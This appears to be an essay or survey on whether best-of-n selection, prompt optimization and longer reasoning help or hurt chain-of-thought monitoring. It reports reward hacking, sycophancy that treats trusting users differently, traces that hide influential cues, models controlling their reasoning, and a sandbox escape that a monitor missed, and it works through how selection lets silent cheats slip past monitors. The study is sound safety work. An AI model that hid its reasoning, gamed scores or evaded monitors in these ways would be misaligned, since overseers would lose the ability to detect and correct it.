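A code requires a convention shared by its writer and reader. In a reasoning trace the model is both, because it bases later words on those it has already written. Selection with fixed weights does not change how the model writes or reads. A scorer may happen to favour traces that contain an odd phrase, but the model still responds to that phrase as it did before, so the phrase cannot take on a new meaning for it. Best-of-n also cannot affect the reasoning, because the scorer compares traces only after the model has finished them and their answers. Training, however, can adjust both writing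 and reading over many rounds, so it could establish a convention that earned reward.

This is a deduction from how selection works, and it has two limits. First, a model may already have learned a code in training, and selection could then favour traces that use it, up to the np ceiling. Second, the deduction assumes that nothing carries over from one request to the next. Wahi notes that a system can adapt without any change to its weights, for instance through a memory that later runs share. If a system stored its selected traces and showed them to the model as examples, the model might pick up a pattern from them. If a developer trained the model on those traces, the pattern could enter the weights.

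Even where the deduction holds, it covers only reasons hidden in a code. A model can also leave a reason out, as the model did when it switched its answer to match a professor's opinion without mentioning the professor.

### Exploits written into the prompt

The np ceiling does not cover automatic prompt improvement, because a new prompt changes p itself. A single instruction could turn a one-in-a-million behaviour into the usual one. If a system also uses best-of-n, the ceiling is relative to the model's behaviour under the new prompt, which may already be very different from its behaviour under the old one. The optimistic case for prompt search therefore needs a different argument, which is that people can read the new prompt.

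Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested this idea in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*. They used a form of automatic prompt improvement from *GEPA* (2025). One language model, the optimizer, reads another model's attempts and the scores a reward function gave them, then rewrites the instructions for that second model, the executor.

The researchers built three settings whose reward functions had deliberate flaws. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint towards a wrong answer, and the model earned more reward for following it. In the second, simulated users asked about mistaken or speculative ideas, and the model could see notes on how each user had treated earlier advice. Agreeing earned more reward with users who trusted AI uncritically, but not with sceptical ones. In the third, the model built chains of words, such as ROCK, ROLL, DICE, in which each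 neighbouring pair forms a familiar phrase, and then criticised its own work. The grader read the criticism, so admitting a weak link could reduce the reward.

For comparison, Biddulph and Carroll trained models on the same rewards by reinforcement learning. A significant majority of the optimized prompts that led to frequent exploitation described the exploit. Trained models that exploited the reward at similar rates mentioned the exploit less consistently in their reasoning traces. This pattern held in all three settings.

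One optimized prompt for the second setting contains explicit instructions to look through the notes and sort users into sceptics, who check facts or consult professionals, and believers, who act on advice without review. Under these instructions, the model should tell a sceptic that there is no scientific evidence for the suspicion, and tell a believer that the suspicion is true. The trained models' traces sometimes included an admission that the model did not believe the user's delusion, but very rarely any mention that it was treating trusting users differently.

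The comparison is informative but uneven, because a prompt applies to every answer while a trace covers only one. The main result therefore doesn't show that selection keeps traces readable. Biddulph and Carroll also deliberately chose settings in which a model can exploit the reward without reasoning about it in writing, which put the traces at a disadvantage. The most relevant evidence is a smaller finding from the second setting, where the executor's own traces under the optimized prompt also explained the strategy clearly, probably because the prompt had spelled it out. In that setting, optimization with fixed weights gave a monitor better evidence than training did.

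Developers can also edit readable instructions. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete the parts of each optimized prompt that described the exploit. The flawed reward generally fell, while exploitation became rarer and performance by the intended standard improved. The prompts had evidently contained some useful advice alongside the exploits. Developers can't edit a trained model's weights in this way, although they can retrain the model.

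*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) gives a separate example of a strategy that readers can inspect. Its agents could query a designated channel for information, but GEPA found prompts that had some of them predict what they needed from visible features of the task. The published prompts contain the rules for making these predictions.

### What a readable prompt can miss

An optimized prompt records what the search added, so it may contain nothing about a habit the model already had. This happened in an early version of the word-chain setting, where the task asked the model to judge its phrases "with a ruthlessly critical eye". The executor often wrote no criticism at all, even before optimization. That habit already earned reward, so optimization didn't need to add it to the prompt. Biddulph and Carroll had to change the task to demand as many objections as possible to each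 phrase. A developer who inspected only the optimized prompt in the early version could have wrongly concluded that the model was behaving well. The np ceiling has a similar gap because it limits only what optimization adds.

A prompt can also cause an exploit without describing it. In a few cases the editing model removed the main description of the exploit but left wording that still encouraged it, so exploitation fell but did not disappear. An instruction to use words such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model support users' delusions with pseudoscience. In the multiple-choice setting, some hints took the form of a fake grading script, and telling the model that its job was to interact with such a script made it copy the script's answer more often. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful human reader could probably spot such wording. That seems plausible for one short prompt,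 but less so for a long one that changes every week.

Wahi reports a case from a production system in which another language model judged the system's written rationales. A change to the prompt made the system adopt the vocabulary that the judge preferred. The share of rationales that passed the judge's check rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in finding defects stayed the same. The judge had become a less reliable measure of the quality of the work, even though the weights were fixed and anyone could read the new prompt. The pessimistic view predicts this kind of change, although the rationales justified the system's findings and were not necessarily its reasoning.

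A reader can see what an optimized prompt tells the model to do, but may not be able to tell why the optimizer settled on it. *Reflection in the Dark* (2026) criticises the optimizer GEPA for leaving no interpretable record of how it arrives at a prompt. When GEPA started from a defective prompt on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it reduced accuracy from 23.81% to 13.50%.

A more practical obstacle is that in two of the three settings, no optimized prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Developers who want the extra performance will train the model, and some of the strategies that training produces may be hard to put into words. That would also weaken the comparison, because prompt search could look more transparent partly because it misses those strategies. Comparing models with similar rates of exploitation reduces this problem but may not remove it. Biddulph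 and Carroll narrowed the gap in reward by showing the optimizer examples from a trained model, which helped even without that model's reasoning traces.

Finally, readability depends on how the search writes its prompts. GEPA's optimizer is a language model that writes ordinary prose, and Biddulph and Carroll never saw it produce a completely uninterpretable prompt. They don't expect it to unless somebody trains the optimizer to write that way. Other methods use the model's gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would alter the output, and can produce strings of tokens that look random. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) found that an unintelligible string can often replace an ordinary prompt and produce much the same behavior. These methods also leave the weights fixed, but a person reading the prompt learns almost nothing about how it affects the model.

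## The view that more thinking makes models easier to monitor

A developer can also spend extra computation on a single trace by letting the model think longer before it answers. Supporters expect this to help a monitor. A longer trace has more places where a plan, a doubt or an outside influence can show. And if a model can't solve a task without written steps, it has to put those steps where a monitor can read them.

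Suppose that each step of a misbehaving trace has a 2% chance of giving the misbehaviour away, whatever the other steps contain. The chance that at least one of k steps does so is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ᵏ

which is 18% for 10 steps, 64% for 50 and 87% for 100. (These numbers are invented.) Length also gives the monitor more chances to be wrong. If each harmless step sets off a false alarm one time in a thousand, a harmless trace of 100 steps sets one off 9.5% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, which they may not be. A model that leaves the professor's opinion out of its first ten steps may leave it out of the next ninety for the same reason.

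Evidence that long thinking helps a monitor does not show that best-of-n or majority voting does. Suppose a model generates 8,000 tokens, either as one long trace or as eight traces of 1,000 tokens each. If the monitor receives only the highest-scoring of the eight, it reads an eighth as much text as it would with the long trace, and that text was selected by score, while the long trace was not.

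### Reasoning models and the professor's opinion

*Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) compares three models trained to reason at length with ordinary chat models. An earlier version, a research note titled *Inference-Time-Compute*, covered only two reasoning models.

Chua and Evans asked each model multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, with and without a cue such as a Stanford professor's opinion. Another cue was a black square that marked the right answer in a series of easy example questions, then appeared beside a possibly wrong option in the real question. They kept the cases where the model switched to the cued option when the cue was present. A judge model then decided whether the trace identified the cue as a reason for the change, which required more than repeating the cue.

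| Cue | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| Black square | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| Long argument for an option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| Answer inserted as the model's own | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model with DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged the professor cue only 7% of the time. When the cue was a user asking "Are you sure?", every model acknowledged it close to 0% of the time. The reasoning models still scored higher on a measure that also penalises false acknowledgements, so they were not just listing everything in the prompt.

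Length is a weak explanation, even though the reasoning models' traces were often two to five times as long. Chua and Evans point out in the earlier note that the ordinary Gemini and Qwen models still wrote 10 to 15 sentences, and acknowledging a cue takes only one. Telling ordinary models to include all relevant factors did not help significantly either.

Training is at least as plausible an explanation as more thinking. DeepSeek-R1's training mostly rewarded correct final answers, whereas developers of ordinary models have usually rewarded responses that look good as a whole, including the reasoning. When DeepSeek trained an ordinary Llama model on R1's traces, the rate at which it acknowledged the professor rose from near zero to 48%. Chua and Evans did not run one model at several lengths, and they note that forcing a reasoning model to be brief would take it outside the conditions it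 was trained for. Their main result therefore compares differently trained models and can't show what raising the effort setting would do.

A smaller experiment in the same paper does hold the weights fixed, but it concerns selection among responses. For questions where a cue had changed the answer, Chua and Evans drew ten more responses from the reasoning model and looked for two with the same answer, one that acknowledged the cue and one that didn't. The one that didn't was shorter 69% of the time for Gemini, 73% for DeepSeek and 82% for Qwen, compared with the 50% expected by chance. GPT-4o, asked to rate how well responses followed instructions, also rated that response higher in 63% to 71% of the comparisons that were not ties.

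So a system that kept the shorter or better-rated of two such traces would leave a monitor with less evidence. This directly supports the pessimistic view, but it covers only questions where the model produced both kinds of trace, and the cues were artificial.

### Training for shorter reasoning

If length itself carries the evidence, then making traces shorter should destroy some of it. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested this by training three open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, to write less. They used reinforcement learning on competition mathematics, with three ways of applying the pressure:

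- ThinkPrune cuts every response off at a fixed limit and rewards the model if the correct answer arrives in time.
- GLP, a group length penalty, favours correct responses that are shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.
- L1 puts a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it in either direction.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers asked how much a trace helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. Three other language models saw a case and the answer, for example whether a particular patient has diabetes, and predicted the answer for a similar patient. They did this with and without the trace. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the trace provides:

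gain = (accuracy with trace − accuracy without trace) / (1 − accuracy without trace)

For the original Olmo model, the trace raised the observers' accuracy from 64.2% to 77.9%, a gain of 13.7 points, or 38% of the 35.8 points possible.

The gain fell significantly in 11 of 15 combinations of model and method. L1 shortened Olmo's traces by around 70% and reduced the gain to about 21%. But GLP shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65% and the gain rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. Across the 15 combinations, changes in the gain correlated weakly with changes in length (0.46) and strongly with changes in consistency (0.87), which is how often the model repeats its most common answer. If a model gives its most common answer only 60% of the time, no observer can predict its answer correctly more often than that, however good the trace is.

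Olmo's diabetes predictions are the clearest case. The original model predicted diabetes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no diabetes for 99% of the others, and its traces cited glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training, with a target of 1,000 tokens, it predicted diabetes for 91% of the diabetic group, about half of the prediabetic group and a quarter of those with normal glucose. The traces still presented glucose as the main factor, but the gain had fallen from 76.7% to 11.8%. Much of the measured loss of faithfulness is therefore a change in how predictably the model behaves. The traces themselves did become more misleading when the similar case had a different answer, by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 combinations.

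Monitorability held up better. Lewis-Lim and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash read only the traces and judge whether a cue had influenced the answer. They scored monitorability with a version of the measure that multiplies recall by specificity. In one test, the cue was information about a user's views, which might lead the model to say what the user wanted to hear. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even with traces up to 70% shorter. The shortest traces still tended to start with a summary of the user's profile and relate the answer to it.

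The other test used 150 medical exam questions, each with an added line saying that most colleagues believe a wrong option or that doctors most often diagnose it. Scores fell by 0.1 or less for most trained models. With L1 and a target of 512 tokens, however, they fell by more than 0.2 on all three models, including from 0.87 to 0.62 on Qwen3-4B.

The evidence disappeared in two ways. On Qwen3-8B, of the responses that gave the cued answer, the monitor judged that 40% had traces that ignored the cue, compared with 6% for the original model. On Qwen3-4B, the trace more often mentioned the cue but treated it as agreeing with a clinical argument, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". Such cases rose from 11% to 37%. A search for the word "colleagues" would find the cue, but the trace would give little evidence that the cue had decided the answer.

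Token count mattered less than how far training had compressed the traces from the model's usual length. At the 512-token target, Olmo wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but it scored 0.49 on the medical cues, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. The damage may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that further training without any monitor's verdicts restored much of the monitorability that models had lost through compression.

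### One model at several budgets

L1 can run at several target lengths with the same weights, which also allows a comparison that Chua and Evans could not make. The faithfulness gains were as follows.

| Model after L1 training | 512-token target | 1,000-token target | 3,000-token target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30.6% | 26.4% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6% | 24.3% | 26.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | 21.5% | 21.3% | 20.3% |

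Longer thinking did not reliably make these traces more faithful, and on Qwen3-8B it made them less faithful. All three models were also slightly less consistent at 3,000 tokens than at 512.

The monitorability results on the medical cues are more favourable to the view. Qwen3-4B's monitorability was lowest with the 512-token target, higher with 1,000 and close to the original model's with 3,000. The cue also swayed it less as the target increased. Mentioning the colleagues' supposed belief raised the probability of the cued answer by 31 percentage points at 512 tokens, 28 at 1,000 and 23 at 3,000. For that model, more thinking reduced the cue's influence and made what remained easier to detect, so the rate of undetected influence should have fallen for both reasons. Olmo did not show the same benefit, since the same cue's effect was 32 points at 512 tokens and 35 at 3,000. The tests with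 users' views left little room for improvement, because even the short traces revealed the influence.

These small models had just been trained to meet a length target, so a frontier model at an ordinary effort setting might behave differently. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) varies the reasoning budget directly, but it measures cognitive bias rather than monitorability. Its results give little support to the idea that more reasoning text works like careful deliberation. It also records the tokens each model actually used, because the requested budget controls token use less directly than the interface suggests. Any test of monitorability at different effort settings would need to record actual token use too.

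### Text written after the answer is settled

Extra text is less useful to a monitor if the model has already settled on an answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to identify when nine open models did so on seven sets of reasoning problems. After each written step, they decoded the model's internal state into a probability for the correct answer, and counted the model as committed if this was above 30%. They then compared this commitment with whether the answer had appeared in the trace by that step.

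The internal probability and the trace agreed on only 61.9% of steps on average. The researchers sorted the mismatches into overlapping categories, and 58.0% fell into one where the internal probability had stopped moving but the trace still appeared to deliberate. Much of the text in these steps evidently did not help the model reach its answer. Replacing the text of steps that fell only into this category left accuracy essentially unchanged, while replacing neighbouring or random steps reduced it more. Cutting the trace off at such a step gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it off at a random one.

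The mismatch also tended to be greater where writing out the reasoning improved accuracy most (a correlation of −0.42), though much of that correlation comes from one set of planning problems, ProsQA. On ProsQA, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces was right 98.3% of the time, but its internal commitment matched its text on only 33% of steps. A monitor therefore can't assume that traces reflect the model's reasoning most accurately on the hardest problems.

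These results weaken the claim that twice as much text gives a monitor twice as much evidence, but they don't show that the extra text is useless. Li and colleagues measured when the correct answer formed in ordinary reasoning problems, where there was no misbehaviour to detect. A coding agent could decide to tamper with a test in its second step and still describe the tampering in its fiftieth.

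### What the argument from necessity requires

The stronger case for long traces is Korbak and colleagues' necessity argument, which does not depend on how much a model writes. The argument supports monitoring for a particular kind of misbehaviour only if three conditions hold. The task must be too hard for the model to do without writing. The misbehaviour itself, not just the honest part of the work, must require written steps. And the model must be unable to write those steps in a form that the monitor misses.

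If all three conditions hold, the argument also covers selection. A trace that succeeds at the misbehaviour while leaving out the steps that would reveal it would be extremely rare, so the np ceiling would keep best-of-n from returning one often. If the conditions hold less strongly and such traces are merely uncommon, best-of-n could return them more often.

This view depends on the misbehaviour itself needing written steps. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) recount that an earlier paper led by Scott Emmons attributed the known failures of monitoring to models not needing their traces, having worked out the answer internally before writing a justification. The earlier paper argued that a trace becomes monitorable when it is necessary, and its experiments found monitoring to be perfect or nearly so in such cases.

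Bürger and colleagues think this division is too coarse. For example, a model diagnosing a patient may need to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, yet take the patient's age into account in a single pass through the network, without writing anything about it. The model would then need the trace to make the diagnosis, but the patient's age, which is the influence the monitor is looking for, could affect the diagnosis without the trace.

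They tested open models on hard classification tasks, using answers that the models could almost never have reached without a reasoning trace. Some details in the prompt systematically changed these answers but almost never appeared in the traces as reasons. In a follow-up test, most of this influence could not be introduced after the reasoning was complete, so the details seem to have biased the reasoning as it was written. This unacknowledged influence is a more serious problem for a monitor than a justification written afterwards, because here the text contributed to the answer.

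The tasks were harmless, and the largest model had 31 billion parameters. Bürger and colleagues still expect traces to be monitorable when the model must devote many consecutive steps to the misbehaviour, as long as it has not learned to disguise its reasoning. A complicated sabotage plan might require that many steps, but a slight preference for one kind of patient, or for an answer the user would like, probably would not.

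### Whether models can shape what they write

A monitor can miss even necessary reasoning if the model can control how that reasoning appears. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported testing this ability, called controllability, in 13 reasoning models. The researchers created more than 13,000 tasks by adding instructions about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain keywords, to problems from existing benchmarks. The models followed the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of traces. Often a model wrote in its trace that it was breaking the instruction but continued to break it.

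The models became worse at controlling their reasoning when they thought for longer. This is the best evidence that long thinking itself could preserve monitorability, because it comes from letting the same models reason at greater length. A natural explanation is that a model has more opportunities to slip when it has to avoid a word for 5,000 tokens than for 500. But following a user's instruction about lowercase letters is only a stand-in for hiding a plan. A model might be much better or worse at leaving out something incriminating for its own reasons.

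OpenAI also tried automatic prompt improvement. The optimized prompts increased control on the instructions used in the search, but the gains transferred poorly to new kinds of instruction. Selection among samples could have a larger effect. If a model follows an instruction in 15.4% of single traces, picking the best of eight traces with a scorer that checks for compliance could raise that to as much as 74%. Starting from 0.1%, the same method could reach at most 0.8%. Low controllability therefore also protects against selection, but much less at 15.4% than at 0.1%.

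Reinforcement learning also reduced controllability in the March study. In one small Olmo model trained on mathematics, the controllability score fell by more than a factor of ten. In OpenAI's November 2026 study, however, Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase controllability. Developers therefore cannot count on reinforcement learning to reduce controllability, and an effort setting that helps a monitor today might help less on a model with a different training history.

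### Whether models still need to write

The November study also found that models' ability to reason without a trace improved as base models, which have only learned to predict text, got better at predicting it. Some architecture changes improved this ability too. Better text prediction is one of developers' main goals in building larger models, so the set of tasks that require written reasoning is likely to shrink even if nobody intends it to.

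The UK institute gave models mathematics problems to solve without any written working, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). GPT-6 Astra could solve problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems estimated to take such a student up to about 6 minutes.

The jump means that models no longer need to write out their reasoning for many moderately hard tasks. It is less clear how much this matters for simple misbehaviour. Deciding to patch a clock so that a test passes is surely easier than a 40-minute competition problem, and perhaps easier than a 6-minute one. If so, older models did not need to write such plans down either, and monitors caught them because the models tended to do so anyway. Training can change that tendency even if the model gains no new ability to reason silently.

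The institute's results on control are more encouraging for long traces. Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but still had great difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions to omit the content, and 凤凰网 notes that the report has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. The results fit OpenAI's March finding that control falls as traces get longer, and they give developers some reason to prefer one very long trace to many short ones when trying to catch a concealed plan.

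In the technical report accompanying AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Taylor and colleagues say that some of the properties that monitorability depends on have weakened faster than they expected. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) had already described Astra as both more capable and better at avoiding monitoring. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on LessWrong, says greater capability only partly explains this. It also points out that OpenAI's evidence that Astra is well behaved comes largely from monitoring its reasoning.

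Monitoring only a model's actions is not an easy replacement for monitoring its reasoning. In another of the institute's tests, models tried to break out of a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions without seeing their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off refused to try in 64% of runs. It escaped unnoticed in 45% of the remaining runs, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions, because the long series of necessary steps revealed the misbehaviour.

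## What the score rewards

A selector can score each sample on its answer, the text of its reasoning trace, or a monitor's verdict. Pessimists and optimists about monitoring often disagree because they assume different scores. Selecting from the same eight samples can leave a monitor's recall unchanged under one score and sharply reduce it under another.

### How selection changes the mix of traces

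Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new information, describes what any selector does to a model's traces. Pick one candidate at random before the system scores anything. Let P(trace) be the probability that the model wrote a particular trace, and P(selected | trace) the probability that the system will return a candidate with that trace. Then

P(trace | selected) = P(selected | trace) × P(trace) / P(selected)

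P(selected) is the same for every trace, so

P(trace | selected) ∝ P(selected | trace) × P(trace)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The model's weights and the prompt fix P(trace), and the score enters only through P(selected | trace).

Best-of-n selects one of n candidates, so P(selected) is 1/n and selection multiplies a trace's probability by n × P(selected | trace). Since a probability is at most one, the multiplier is at most n, the limit the optimistic view relies on. In a system that redraws flagged drafts, P(selected | trace) is the probability that the monitor passes the trace. Khalaf and colleagues also describe an ideal selector, which raises the score most for a given KL divergence. Its multiplier is proportional to e^(λ × score), where λ sets the strength of selection.

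These multipliers do not change the text of any trace. A monitor that is not used in the selection is therefore as likely to flag a given trace after selection as before, so its recall can change only if the mix of misbehaving traces changes.

### Case A: a score for the answer

Suppose a coding model works honestly in 90% of its traces. In 5% it cheats openly, writing out the trick in the trace, and in the other 5% it cheats silently. A monitor flags 5% of the honest traces, 90% of the open cheats and 20% of the silent ones. Without selection, the monitor's recall is 55%, and undetected cheats make up 4.5% of all traces.

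Suppose the system draws eight traces and scores only the code, and that any cheating solution beats any honest one. The system returns honest work only if all eight traces are honest, so the share of outputs that cheat is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57.0%. Open and silent cheats are equally likely to win, so recall stays at 55%. But the undetected rate rises to 57.0% × 45%, or 25.6%, nearly six times what it was, even though each trace is as readable as before.

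That result depends heavily on cheats outscoring honest attempts. Suppose instead that the score is pass or fail, cheats always pass, and the system returns a random passing candidate. If honest attempts pass 10% of the time, 43% of outputs are cheats. That falls to 18% if honest attempts pass half the time, and to 11% if they pass 90% of the time, barely above the original 10%. Answer-only selection is therefore most dangerous on tasks the model can rarely do honestly.

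With a pass-or-fail score, the quantity to measure is the share of passing solutions that are cheats. On any one problem, the passing solutions the system returns contain that same share of cheats, however many candidates it draws. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measures this share for several models on coding tasks, and the highest figure is 0.41, for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B after reinforcement learning. Training produced that cheating, so the figure shows only how much cheating an answer score could let through.

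*SpecBench* (2026) comes closer to testing selection itself. Coding agents searched for solutions using visible tests, and the researchers checked the solutions with hidden tests. Scores on the visible tests were nearly perfect across most combinations of agent and search method, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Keeping the best solution so far sometimes preserved real improvements and sometimes kept the search on code that suited only the visible tests. *SpecBench* counts the whole gap between visible and hidden scores as reward hacking. That seems too broad, since *Countdown-Code* points out that failing hidden tests does not by itself show cheating.

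*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) counts cheating more directly, in agents working on long tasks in a computer terminal. At each turn, one model proposed four or eight actions and another picked the one it judged most likely to make genuine progress. A judge with access to the tests and reference solutions then examined every attempt that passed. It labelled 4 of 430 attempts (0.9%) as reward hacking without selection and 13 of 1,870 (0.7%) with selection. Nine of those 13 cases came from runs with four candidates per turn and four from runs with eight, so reward hacking did not increase with the number of candidates.

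This result is encouraging for selection, but the conditions were favorable. The two models that proposed actions already passed 73% and 47% of attempts without help, so honest work was often good enough. The selector could see the results of tests the agent had already run, but not the benchmark's final check, so it could not select directly for passing that check. In one attempt, the selector still chose the shortcut, picking an action that tried to reach the benchmark's public code repository and then actions that downloaded the repository and read the reference solution.

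An answer score also can't remove bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions and labelled the errors in them. They found reasoning errors in 107 solutions, 24 of which still reached the right answer. Keeping only solutions with right answers would cut the share with flawed reasoning from 45% to 16%. Checking the answer can't detect any of the 24 flawed solutions that remain, even though its balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) on the full set is 0.888.

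The same experiment casts doubt on the assumption that recall stays at 55% in Case A. When the researchers told monitors that a trace's own wrong answer was known to be correct, the flag rate was 39 percentage points lower than when the monitors had no reference answer. Even Fable 5, one of the strongest monitors, went from flagging 83% of these traces to 19%. A monitor that is told a solution has passed every test might also flag fewer traces, and its recall would then fall even though the mix of traces had not changed. However, the traces in this experiment contained ordinary physics mistakes, and nobody has shown that the effect is as large for cheating.

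### Case B: a score that also depends on the trace

Now suppose the selector ranks cheating that goes unmentioned in the trace above honest work, and honest work above cheating that is mentioned. This could happen if cheating raises the code's score but any mention of a trick in the trace lowers the total score by more.

With eight samples, the system returns a silent cheat whenever at least one of the eight is a silent cheat. The share of outputs that cheat is therefore 1 − 0.95⁸, or 33.7%. An open cheat is returned only if all eight samples are open cheats, which practically never happens. Recall therefore drops to 20%, the rate at which the monitor catches silent cheats, and the share of outputs that are undetected cheats is 33.7% × 80%, or 26.9%.

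That undetected rate is almost the same as in Case A, even though there is far less cheating. The harm in Case A comes entirely from more cheating, while here it arises partly because the cheats that the monitor was good at catching are gone.

A penalty on open cheating does little damage by itself. Suppose the selector rejects open cheats and treats honest work and silent cheats alike. Then 5.3% of outputs cheat, recall is again 20%, and the undetected rate is 4.2%, slightly lower than without selection. The jump to 26.9% requires a score that ranks silent cheating above honest work. A rule that favours tidy traces would produce that ranking only if it were combined with an answer score on which cheating can beat honest work.

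The fall in recall also depends on the gap between the monitor's 90% and 20% flagging rates. If it flagged both kinds of cheating equally often, no ranking of the two could change its recall. Some kinds of misbehaviour are much easier for real monitors to detect than others. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), monitors missed violations of safety rules and permissions least often, while their miss rates for flattery and bias stayed high. Miss rates for specification gaming fell in between and varied widely between monitors.

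No experiment has found a scorer with the strict ranking in Case B. The nearest evidence is from Chua and Evans' experiment, where GPT-4o tended to rate traces higher when they left out a cue. The traces being compared had the same answer, so the result doesn't show whether undisclosed cheating would score higher than honest work.

### Case C: a monitor's verdict as the score

In the last version of the example, the system redraws until the monitor passes a trace. The monitor passes 95% of honest traces, 10% of open cheats and 80% of silent cheats. Multiplying these rates by how common each kind is gives 85.5%, 0.5% and 4% of all drafts, so 90% pass. Cheats make up 4.5 of those 90 points, or 5.0% of delivered outputs.

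Cheating has halved, but the same monitor catches none of what remains, as in the earlier redrawing example. The rate of undetected cheating rises slightly, from 4.5% to 5.0%, because the system replaces each flagged output with a new one that may be an undetected cheat.

False alarms also raise the share of delivered outputs that involve cheating, because they remove honest work. If the monitor flagged 30% of honest traces instead of 5%, that share would be 6.7%. Developers often accept false alarms in exchange for fewer misses, and *AutoMonitor-Bench* found this trade-off across monitors.

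"Catches none" also holds only if the monitor would give the same verdict on a second reading, and language models often don't. In an example from Fu and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B read one trace four times and found evidence of the influence once. Rerunning a monitor might therefore catch a few more cases, but mostly those where its verdict varies between readings.

A separate monitor gives a better measurement. Suppose it has the same flag rates as the original monitor, and its errors on each kind of trace are independent of the original's. After selection, open cheats make up 0.6% of outputs and silent cheats 4.4%. The separate monitor flags 90% of the open cheats and 20% of the silent ones, so its recall is 27.8% and it leaves 3.6% of outputs as undetected cheats. Its recall would have been 55% before selection, but the filter has already removed most of the open cheats, which are easier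 to detect.

### When two monitors miss the same cheats

Independence is the assumption in Case C that most needs checking. Suppose both monitors flag a share *f* of some kind of trace, and the correlation between their verdicts on it is ρ, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means identical verdicts. Both flag a share *f*² + ρ*f*(1 − *f*). Subtracting this from *f* leaves *f*(1 − *f*)(1 − ρ), the share that only the separate monitor flags. The original monitor passes a share 1 − *f*, so on the traces it passes, the separate monitor flags

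*f* × (1 − ρ)

If ρ is the same for open and silent cheats, recall in the example becomes 27.8% × (1 − ρ).

Researchers have measured such correlations mainly for models that judge answers, not for monitors that read traces. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two responses and recorded when each was wrong. Among ten judges built from five small open models, the average correlation between errors was 0.21. Among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, it was 0.56 on one dataset and 0.60 on another, even though they come from three different companies. Between frontier models and small open ones, it was 0.07. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models that judged whether one sentence follows from another.

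| Correlation (ρ) | Measured between | Separate monitor's recall | Undetected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Assumed in the example | 27.8% | 3.6% |
| 0.07 | Frontier and small open judges | 25.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.21 | Ten small open judges | 21.9% | 3.9% |
| 0.39 | Nine judges of sentence pairs | 16.9% | 4.2% |
| 0.56 | GPT, Claude and Grok | 12.2% | 4.4% |
| 1 | Identical verdicts | 0% | 5.0% |

The lower rows may understate the separate monitor's recall. The formula requires the correlation within one kind of trace, but the published figures cover mixed sets in which some items are harder for every judge. The example already includes some of that shared difficulty, because open cheating is easier for both monitors to spot. Their verdicts over all cheats therefore have a correlation of 0.49 even when they are independent within each kind. If 0.56 were the correlation over all cheats, the separate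 monitor's recall would be 55% × (1 − 0.56), or 24%, twice the figure in the table.

Kohli tested how much of the measured correlation comes from shared difficulty by shuffling each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, measured by how much 100 human annotators disagreed. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty for people explains little of the correlation. This is some reason to expect monitors to share errors even within one kind of trace, although items that are hard for models are not necessarily hard for people.

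Choosing a monitor from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more correlated errors among models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges were about as correlated across companies as within them. Both found stronger correlation among more accurate models. Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, also found that competent monitors agreed more closely in their suspicion scores when reading sabotaged code. A weak monitor may therefore seem like a good partner for a strong one because it looks more independent, but the formula above assumes equal flag rates, and a weak monitor may catch less.

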